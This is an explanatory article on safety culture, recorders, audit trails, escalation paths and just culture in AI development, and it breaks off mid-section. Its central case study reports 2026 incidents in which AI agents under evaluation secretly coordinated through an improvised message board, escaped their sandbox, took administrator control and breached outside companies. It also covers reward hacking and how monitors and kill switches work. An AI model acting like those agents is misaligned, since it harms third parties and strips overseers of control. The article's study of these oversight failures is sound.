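# Safety culture and flight recorders for AI: openness, audit trails and incident investigation in AI development

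## What safety culture and flight recorders are, and why both are proposed for AI

Safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry, is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with speed or cost. A flight recorder is a crash-resistant device that stores a record of what an aircraft and its crew did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) needs a counterpart of each. Companies that build or run AI systems would get their staff to report problems, and would act on those reports. They would also record what their systems do, securely enough for someone to find out later why one failed. Both ideas cover accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

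### Safety culture after Chernobyl

In April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. That August, Soviet officials presented their account to foreign experts in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the meeting but did not define it until five years later. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. INSAG distinguished the framework that managers set up from the way staff at every level respond to it. It said a plant's written policy should make clear that safety overrides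 production and project schedules if necessary. INSAG expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

The IAEA group, INSAG, also changed its mind about Chernobyl. In 1986 it gave considerable weight to the Soviet account, which blamed the operating staff almost entirely. In its second report, in 1992, it shifted the emphasis to the design of the reactor and its control rods, and conceded that some of the operators' supposed rule violations had not been violations. It still thought critical actions by the operators were "most ill judged", but it now found a deficient safety culture among designers and regulators as well as in the control room.

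James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, complained that the IAEA definition specified an ideal without the means of achieving it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, held that managers can build such a culture piece by piece, because an organisation can change its practices far more easily than its members' values. What he wanted was an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of whatever determines its safety. In most important respects, he wrote, an informed culture is a safety culture. It depends on four others:

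- A reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses.
- A just culture, which encourages and even rewards people for safety information but draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty. Sabotage and reckless rule-breaking deserve sanctions, and staff would not find a system credible that excused them.
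- A flexible culture, in which control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency and returns to the normal hierarchy afterwards.
- A learning culture, which means the competence to draw the right conclusions from the information and the will to carry out major reforms.

Reason took his practical examples from aviation, among them NASA's confidential reporting system. He also cited the difference in risk between the world's airlines. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 260,000, a factor of 42, although the airlines flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason judged, without measuring it, that safety culture probably accounted for most of the gap, but airlines also differ in their finances and in the countries they fly from.

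### What aircraft record, and what investigators may do with it

An airliner carries two kinds of recorder. The flight data recorder stores readings such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and control positions. Current models collect thousands of these parameters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that they typically hold the latest 17 to 25 hours, with new data overwriting old. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, their radio traffic and background sounds such as alarms. An investigator with both can establish that an engine lost power and whether the pilots noticed.

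The idea of recording the cockpit came mainly from David Warren, a chemist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne. In the early 1950s he worked on the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and reasoned that a recording of the crew might reveal causes that the wreckage did not. He built a prototype that stored speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials at first showed little interest and the pilots' union objected to eavesdropping, but British officials were more interested. In 1960 an airliner crashed at Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people aboard. The inquiry could not determine the cause and recommended recorders. Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recorders compulsory.

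The rules for using this evidence come from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted in 1951. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can run separate inquiries. Winfield and colleagues reason that staff will speak openly to a safety investigator if they know that their managers cannot use what they say to discipline them. The Chernobyl reports suggest a further reason to leave blame out of an investigation, because the faults in the reactor's design got too little attention as long as the official account blamed disobedient operators.

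It is hard to isolate how much no-blame investigation has improved aviation safety. In *What IT can learn from aviation safety*, Blay Whitby credits more than 75 years of it with making commercial flying "very, very safe". In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) credit good design and tough certification as well as investigation, which seems more defensible.

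### The argument for an ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, made an early and influential proposal to carry the recorder over to intelligent machines. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) they called for a device that continuously records a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it ethical because, as Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute explains, they thought it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. Their argument, with one premise that they spelled out in later work, goes as follows:

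1. Robots and autonomous systems will have accidents.
2. Without a record of what a robot sensed and what state it was in, nobody can properly discover how and why it caused an accident.
3. Nobody can establish accountability and responsibility without knowing how and why the accident happened.
4. The public is unlikely to trust machines that lack this transparency.
5. Therefore every robot and autonomous system should carry a recorder as standard.

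The claim about evidence in step 2 is the strongest part. Winfield and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. The witnesses can add little except a paramedic's recollection that the robot was moving about aimlessly. The recorder's data show that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub intermittently for 24 hours and had asked aloud for help with the fault. But the log contains no trace of the fall. The investigators learn the probable cause of the damaged sensors only by interviewing a cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week. The investigation needs the recorder, but the recorder's data are far from enough to explain the accident. The same research programme has since staged accidents with volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton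 Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which investigators interviewed the victim and witnesses and weighed their testimony alongside the recorder's data. Such exercises can help to develop an investigation procedure, but they cannot show that recorders reduce accidents.

The claim about public trust is less well supported. It relies on the comparison with airliners, but aircraft design, regulation and accident investigation all improved over the same decades, so the comparison can't show how much of passengers' confidence is due to the flight recorder.

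The proposal departs from the aviation model on accountability. Annex 13 keeps safety investigation separate from blame, whereas Winfield and Jirotka want the recorder partly to establish who is responsible. A later proposal in *Nature Machine Intelligence* goes further. According to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-Driving Cars and Care Bots All Come with Black Box Recorders*, it would rely on insurers, courts and customers, rather than government mandates, to push companies into adopting black boxes. Courts would want the data to decide who is liable. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, instead wants AI investigators to copy air crash investigators and leave liability alone entirely. One record can serve both safety investigations and liability cases, but a company that expects opposing lawyers to read it has a motive to record less.

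The proposal soon spread from robots to software. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021) that it applied to "all robots (and AIs)" and to near misses as well as accidents. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box among its recommended designs for AI systems in general, and proposes that it also record the human operator's behaviour. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft technical standard for using the device in social robots.

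### From the recorder to the audit trail

A robot's recorder covers the machine in operation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes audit trails, defined there as traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation and potentially in its design and testing. Brundage and his colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check what developers claim about their AI systems, and complained that there was no traceable log of how people defined the problem and then designed, developed and ran the system. They cited flight data recorders as a precedent, along with IEC 61508, a safety standard used in the nuclear industry and elsewhere. They recommended that standards bodies work with companies and universities on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI, and publish the results free of charge. They did not expect recording to be the obstacle,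 since developers could already log code changes, training runs and every output of a model. But there was no agreement on which of these to keep, or on how to trade completeness against efficiency and protection from tampering.

Suppose a retailer asks an AI model to remove duplicate customer accounts from its database. A model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with software tools is called an agent. The model itself only produces text, so software called the harness gives it the request, runs any command it writes and returns the result. Because everything passes through the harness, it can also keep an activity log, a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs and actions.

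Suppose the agent deletes 400 genuine accounts. The transcript is the log of that single run, together with any reasoning text the model wrote. An investigator can learn from it that the agent treated people who shared an address as one customer, but not why the agent had permission to delete anything. To find that out, the investigator needs the audit trail, which combines activity logs with records of who built, changed, approved and ran the system. It might include a record that an engineer decided on Monday to widen the agent's permissions, and the name of the manager who approved the change without a test. An AI flight recorder here means the component that continuously captures a system's behaviour and keeps the record secure for later investigation.

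### Why records and culture need each other

Records help prevent accidents only if people act on them, and Chernobyl is again the clearest example. A 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad had already exposed major weaknesses, but the IAEA group found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know what had happened there or why. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the control rod flaw that probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor three years later. Nobody corrected the flaw or did anything to compensate for it. A better recorder would not have helped, because the Soviet nuclear industry already had the information.

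Without records, even willing and competent investigators can only guess at the cause of an accident. In March 2014 a Boeing 777 vanished, probably into the Indian Ocean. Commercial aviation has as strong a habit of investigating accidents as any industry, and in 2013 large jets had only sixteen fatal accidents in over 65 million flying hours. But investigators had no recorder from this aircraft, and Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* said the loss had eluded proper investigation and explanation.

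British Airways combined the two in the 1990s. According to Reason, the airline scanned the flight data recorder from each flight for events outside safe norms, without waiting for a crash or a pilot's report. Technical managers and representatives of the pilots' union discussed the more serious events every month. If an event was serious enough, the union representative talked to the crew and kept their names from management. The airline learned of events that no pilot had reported, and pilots had some assurance that the recordings would not be used to end their careers. An AI company that stores millions of transcripts could search them on similar terms. Brundage and colleagues warned that sharing information about incidents would not be enough without attention to how AI developers run their organisations.

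### Where the aviation analogy breaks down

Many AI failures are harder to notice than a plane crash. Macrae gives the example of a biased diagnostic system that could affect the care of a large number of patients. Some event data recorders for cars capture data only when a specific event triggers them, as the Oxford Robotics Institute notes, and may keep as little as 30 seconds. An airliner's recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours, which is enough only because a crash is noticed at once. If a bias comes to light after six months, either kind of recorder will have overwritten the evidence or never captured it. Routine scanning, as at British Airways, reduces this problem if someone can say beforehand what an abnormal event looks like, which is easier for a steep descent than for a subtly wrong diagnosis.

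Aircraft investigators use one set of recorders to reconstruct one flight, but a company may have thousands of AI agents running at once, handing work to each other and sharing files. Together, the agents might do something harmful that no single transcript reveals. This risk became concrete in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aviation offers little guidance on recording such groups. The record has to include the messages between agents, with synchronized timestamps, and let an investigator trace an action back to the agent and instruction that began it.

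Engineers build flight recorders to survive fire and impact, but they do not have to worry that the aircraft will alter the recording. An AI agent with access to the computer that stores its log may be able to change or delete entries. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example while following an instruction to free up disk space. Its developer also has access, and has more to lose from an embarrassing record. Physical protection therefore matters less for an AI recorder than who can write to the storage and whether the record is tamper-evident, meaning that a later change can be detected even if nothing prevented it.

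Aviation also has an outside investigator with legal powers. Britain set up the first national air accident investigation agency in 1915, decades before flight recorders became compulsory. Winfield and colleagues point out that where no such body exists, the family of someone like Rose would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and they leave open whom the family should call. Winfield and Jirotka have suggested a driverless-car equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes of Tesla and Uber cars under automated control, with mixed results. Macrae reports that Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations the board made after a fatal crash in 2016. Transport investigators also have no remit over an agent that runs in a data centre and involves no vehicle.

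This may be the hardest of the four differences to overcome through engineering, because an organisation that investigates itself also chooses what to disclose. A Soviet commission that re-examined Chernobyl in 1991 found that reports to the government had identified some of the reactor's design defects within weeks of the explosion. The papers that Soviet officials took to Vienna in August 1986 omitted those defects.

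## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the work

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The Soviet nuclear industry had three years to act on the flaw found at Ignalina, but AI developers may have far less time. According to the timeline in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents that broke into Hugging Face went from the first leak of internal data to running their own commands on the company's servers in less than twelve hours.

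### How to build an escalation path

A developer can decide most of an escalation path in advance. For example, a team might run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no open route to the internet.

The team needs triggers, meaning observations that require whoever makes them to raise the alarm. A useful trigger is something an engineer can check even in the middle of the night, such as the agent sending a request to an outside address or using a password that nobody gave it. "Concerning behaviour" is too vague, because an engineer would first have to decide how bad the event was, often without knowing that a colleague had seen the same thing a month earlier.

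An alarm with a serious trigger has to reach at least the person on call and somebody outside the project, because the team running the experiment has a deadline and will be inclined to accept a harmless explanation. Every alert should include any earlier ones of the same kind.

Whoever receives the alarm must be able to stop the run without asking permission. Toyota gives its assembly workers a version of this authority. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line halts at the end of the work step unless the leader has resolved the problem by then. The worker does not have to prove that the defect matters. Developers can usually interrupt a training run without losing much work, since they regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the latest one. But engineers are unlikely to use this authority if they expect a false alarm to damage their careers,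 so developers also need to protect staff who speak up.

The path also needs a rule for when nobody responds, so that a run doesn't continue just because an engineer is asleep. For example, software can call a second person if nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes, and halt the run if nobody has answered after twenty.

Restarting a run should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken restart may repeat the accident, while a mistaken stop wastes some computing time. The person who approves the restart should not be the one whose project is late, and should know what caused the stop, what has changed since, and whether anyone has tried the same route again and confirmed that it is closed.

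### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face incident is an unusually well documented failure of an escalation path. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes but could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's research network. On 12 May, in an earlier training run, an agent had left a note there asking for a file it could not find. Other agents came across such notes and began to write their own, using Artifactory as an improvised message board.

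By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet. OpenAI reports that around the same time an internal team observed message board activity and instances of disallowed internet access. It does not say whom the team told. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. OpenAI's own claim is narrower, since the team that saw the access may not have understood its cause, and senior staff may not have heard about it.

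On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan of machines on the network for ways in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, and they kept using it for another week.

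Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and took it down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline that day, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a compromised server. But the incident response leaders did not grasp that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

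OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website, and later that day they set up a new message board. They breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. It did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

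The alert that finally led to a stop concerned OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud accounts. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. By then OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs.

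| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees the message board and disallowed internet access | No stop reported | 55 |
| 27 June | Alert about network scanning | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 4 July | Artifactory goes down | Investigates after an alert the next day | 16 |
| 5 July | Responders find an administrator-level compromise | Rebuilds Artifactory, resumes evaluations on 7 July | 15 |
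| 11 July | Agents begin to breach Hugging Face | Unaware | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Asks whether its own data are affected | 4 |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Begins stopping runs the same day | 1 |

These are the shortest defensible counts. OpenAI did not report until 23 July that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy.

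The June alert came 14 days before the breach, and the compromise was discovered six days before it. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But stopping the run in June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI did interrupt the evaluations in July, and the agents were online again within about a day of the restart. Responders had closed the holes they knew about, but the research model had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, and its agents went looking for both again. The restart on 7 July therefore looks at least as harmful as the decision in June. In its account of the restart, OpenAI doesn't say who approved it or mention any test that the rebuilt service had to pass.

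### Did OpenAI's staff grow used to the danger?

In June, responders knew that agents were using the network in a way nobody had intended, and the on-call staff let them continue. One possible explanation comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The design allowed for no damage to them, but engineers found erosion on a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded there was a margin of safety and a second ring as backup, and classed the risk as acceptable. When erosion recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. By 1986 they expected to find damage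 that the original design did not allow for. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but they could not prove the danger to the standard of evidence the programme had come to use.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice a departure from what the design permits, find a reason to accept it, and see nothing bad happen. The departure then becomes the baseline for judging the next one. NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and Vaughan rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken them to keep to their schedule.

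The decision of 27 June could fit this pattern. ExploitGym rewards agents for hacking, so a network scan may have looked like part of the test. Models also sometimes earn their score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking, and OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem that it works on constantly. Staff who regularly see agents cheat might find one more case unremarkable. This is a guess about what the on-call staff were thinking, and OpenAI has published nothing to confirm it.

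Other facts fit the theory poorly. At NASA, many of the same people reviewed the same joint for more than four years and wrote down why each flight was safe. OpenAI's warnings came over six weeks, and there is no sign that the on-call staff in June knew what another team had seen in May. Responders treated the compromise as an emergency when they found it on 5 July. Leaders cannot have grown used to a message board they did not know about. In July, at least, the problem was that the people deciding how to respond lacked information that others in the company had.

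Vaughan called this structural secrecy. In her account, the division of labour in a large organisation hides information even when nobody means to conceal it, because each specialist sees only part of it and reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. At OpenAI, a security responder could find a compromised server, repair it and close the case, while the agents' behaviour was a question for researchers. The company admits that agents' actions do not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

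The published facts therefore support a failure of communication more strongly than normalised deviance, but they do not fully explain the June decision. The on-call staff's notes from that day might. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains no employee's reasoning. The outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research does not cover the June decision, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

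If the message got lost, OpenAI needs wider alerts and a shared history of incidents. If staff saw the danger and accepted it, more alerts could make things worse, because each alert that ends harmlessly makes the next one easier to dismiss. The company would then need a fixed threshold that the people on call cannot reinterpret.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced most of its remedies in August 2026, some as rules already in force and some as work in progress. It said it was developing triggers graded by severity, with a set response for each grade. Its examples of triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board was such coordination, so under this framework the sightings in May and June should both have led to escalation.

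OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives time limits for responding to warnings. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

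On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had made a strong enough case for stopping it. The new rule would require somebody to make the case for letting it continue. The responders still have to judge what counts as conclusive.

The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) whenever a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model then in preparation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

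In August the company was still working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. In November it announced a system that could do the stopping, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the mechanism:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. Any job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.
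2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher sends Control Room a termination request. Control Room then refuses every further request under that number, after a delay of at most 35 seconds.

If Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI at first applied this rule only to research on frontier models, its most advanced, and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

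This design does not rely on each research team to write a working off switch, but it stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process around the model may keep running. Cutting off the model would not undo what it had already done, either. In July, responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

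OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart, but it did not publish who will make each decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That wording leaves open which decisions must go to either body.

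### Would the new monitoring have prevented the breach?

By its own estimate in August, OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the initial activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described how the company had replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

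The claim is plausible. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had no monitors for such misbehaviour running in the July evaluations, so almost any monitor would have been an improvement. But OpenAI strengthened the system after studying this incident, and success on a known case is weak evidence of how it would perform on a new one. Diario TI also notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The figures match the escape that OpenAI's timeline places on the night of 9 July. Agents had already reached a public website almost two days earlier, and an alert then would have given responders about three days before the breach.

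An alert would also have done nothing by itself. OpenAI's security staff got one on 27 June and let the run continue.

On 20 September, the new arrangements were tested when an agent in training found a way to send queries to an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitors flagged the contact after about 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. That was well within the 30-minute goal and much faster than in May or June, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. According to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune, a mechanism that should have halted the training automatically did not work, so engineers had to stop it by hand. OpenAI revised its procedures and then paused the training of its most advanced models.

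It also handled the restart differently from the one in July. It added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the same escape, and decided not to return the model involved to training. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Control Room, which came a month later, addresses the slow stop directly, but it cannot shorten the time people take to decide.

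### When eleven alarms in twelve are false

Responders have good reason to hesitate, because most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose a company monitors a million runs and 1 in 10,000 is serious. Its monitor detects 90% of serious runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones.

- Of the 100 serious runs, the monitor pages staff about 90.
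- Of the 999,900 harmless runs, it pages staff about 1,000.
- Staff therefore get about 1,090 pages, of which 90 are real.

The chance that any one page is real is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8%. The monitor is wrong about only one harmless run in a thousand, but there are so many harmless runs that their false alarms swamp the real ones. Better detection hardly helps. If the monitor caught 99% of serious runs, the share of real pages would rise only to 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

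These figures are invented. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses Control Room to end jobs or how many of those interventions followed false alerts.

If the million runs take a year, staff are paged about three times a day. A responder who dismissed every page unread would be right 92% of the time. With a record like that, people learn to answer more slowly and settle for the first innocent explanation, so normalisation can set in even if nobody decides that the danger is acceptable. After the September incident, OpenAI found that some earlier alerts had understated what agents did. According to Mediafax, when an agent failed to get the information it requested, reviews sometimes took this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, although its requests had left the sandbox.

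One remedy is to check alarms before they reach a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI does this. Lightweight detectors look for patterns in a model's internal activity and are set to miss little, even if that means some false alarms. An AI reviewer examines what they flag, and an investigative agent looks more closely at whatever still seems suspicious. Frontier reinforcement learning runs go straight to the reviewer.

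Suppose a second check in the invented example keeps 90% of the real alarms and discards 90% of the false ones. Staff then get about 81 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 45% are real. But the company now misses 19 serious runs in every 100, up from 10. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a second AI model may well share the first one's blind spots. OpenAI also sends its reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its detectors don't flag, which should reveal some of what the detectors miss.

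Responders can also consider where an alarm comes from. If 1 run in 1,000 is serious, 47% of the original monitor's pages are real. A cyber evaluation with safeguards switched off, in which another team has already seen agents reach the internet, is surely riskier than the average run. The on-call staff on 27 June therefore had better grounds for stopping than the 8% figure alone gave them, if someone had told them what the other team saw in May.

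Even when only 8% of warnings are real, it often makes sense to stop. With eleven false alarms for every real one, staff pause twelve runs to catch one serious one, so pausing is worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than about twelve times the harm done by a single pause. A half-hour pause for every false alarm in the example would delay the average run by less than two seconds. Losing half an hour of computing is also minor compared with what followed the breach. Besides the harm to Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks and had to rebuild a computing cluster, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

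Some cases are more difficult than the average suggests. A large training run lasts for weeks under constant monitoring. If it set off one false alarm a day, and each alarm paused the run for half an hour, the pauses would take up about 2% of its time. That loss is tolerable, but researchers who lose several nights' work to false alarms will start asking for exemptions.

For the most severe alerts, it seems safer to pause a run at once and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's rule lets a run continue for up to 30 minutes while staff decide whether the alert is false. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from its servers. OpenAI has already described a monitor for long-running models that can pause the session and alert the user, who can then let the model continue if the alarm turns out to be false.

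## Protecting people who report mistakes and concerns

An automated monitor can alert staff to an agent's behaviour, but it can't detect that an engineer skipped a check or that a manager dismissed a concern in a meeting. A company learns of these things only if someone reports them, and the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. James Reason proposed a just culture so that such people would come forward.

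### Separating honest error from recklessness

A manager whose project has just failed is badly placed to judge the culprit by instinct, so a just culture needs a procedure. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Just culture* sorts behaviour by what the person knew and chose:

- Human error is an unintended slip or lapse. The manager consoles the person and fixes whatever made the slip likely.
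- At-risk behaviour is a knowing departure from a rule by someone who thinks the risk insignificant or justified. The manager coaches the person. Punishment becomes an option if the person keeps doing it.
- Reckless behaviour is conscious disregard of a substantial or unjustifiable risk, and the normal response is punishment.

Managers classify a case by asking a series of questions, usually adapted from a decision tree that Reason published in 1997. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, includes questions in its *Decision making chart* about whether the person intended the consequences and whether the procedures were available and understandable. EPUT, a National Health Service trust in Essex, also checks for ill health and mitigating circumstances. The key question, known as the substitution test, is whether a competent peer would have done the same in the same situation and with the same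 information. If so, replacing the person would not prevent a repeat, and the organisation should look for the cause in its own arrangements. SwissPSA, which uses an adapted version of the tree, decides uncertain cases in favour of the person under scrutiny.

An engineer at an AI developer might start a sandboxed hacking evaluation with the internet connection open, and the agent might then break into a stranger's server. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the environment online.

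In one version of the story, the engineer tries to turn the connection off with the switch she has always used, but a software update has moved the control and the old switch no longer does anything. Her manager describes the situation to three colleagues without telling them how it ended, and two say they would have used the same switch. Her error was an honest one, so the manager reassures her and has the team remove the old switch and make "disconnected" the default.

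The engineer might instead have known that the rules required her to test the connection before starting, and skipped the test because it takes 20 minutes and had never found a fault. If most of her colleagues skip it too, she passes the substitution test, and the manager would do better to automate the connection test than to reprimand one engineer for a team-wide habit. If her colleagues all run the connection test, the risky habit is her own, so she gets coaching and may face discipline if she does it again.

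Finally, imagine that a colleague had warned her that morning that the sandbox was online and that the same model had attacked outside servers the day before. She could have disconnected the sandbox in a minute, but she let the model run because she didn't want to lose her place in the queue for computing time. Her colleagues say they would have stopped the run. In this case she was reckless, and the company should discipline her.

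The agent does the same damage each time, so a manager who based punishment on damage would punish all three engineers equally. That manager would also let the reckless engineer go unpunished whenever the agent happened to find nothing.

The substitution test is weak in cases like the skipped check, because colleagues who have all drifted into the same habit will excuse one another. Vaughan describes deviance becoming normal at NASA in this way. The verdict on the engineer may still be fair, but somebody should then put the same questions to the managers who tolerated the habit or set the deadline that led to it. Including a peer from another team in the test also helps.

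Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He argues in *A Just Culture in Your Organization* that categorising people's behaviour by assumptions about their intentions only looks simple. In the last version of the story, the verdict depends on whether the engineer took in her colleague's warning, and a manager who wants a culprit can decide that she did. Dekker is right that applying the categories takes judgement. But a company still has to deal with the rare reckless employee, so someone outside the engineer's chain of command should decide, and the engineer should see the evidence and be able to answer it.

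Other critics fear that the procedure excuses negligence, and it does let some careless people pass as unlucky. But the Irish health service, the HSE, holds staff accountable for their actions and choices under its just culture, and the engineer who ignored a warning would lose her job under most versions of it. The company only has to stop punishing honest mistakes. The threat of punishment might make people more careful, but it also gives them a reason not to report the dead switch, and the next engineer will then make the same mistake.

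### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

The best-known evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a researcher at Harvard, joined a team measuring medication errors. Trained investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about errors and read patients' records. Edmondson assessed leadership and working relationships in eight of the units and compared them with the error rates. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors.

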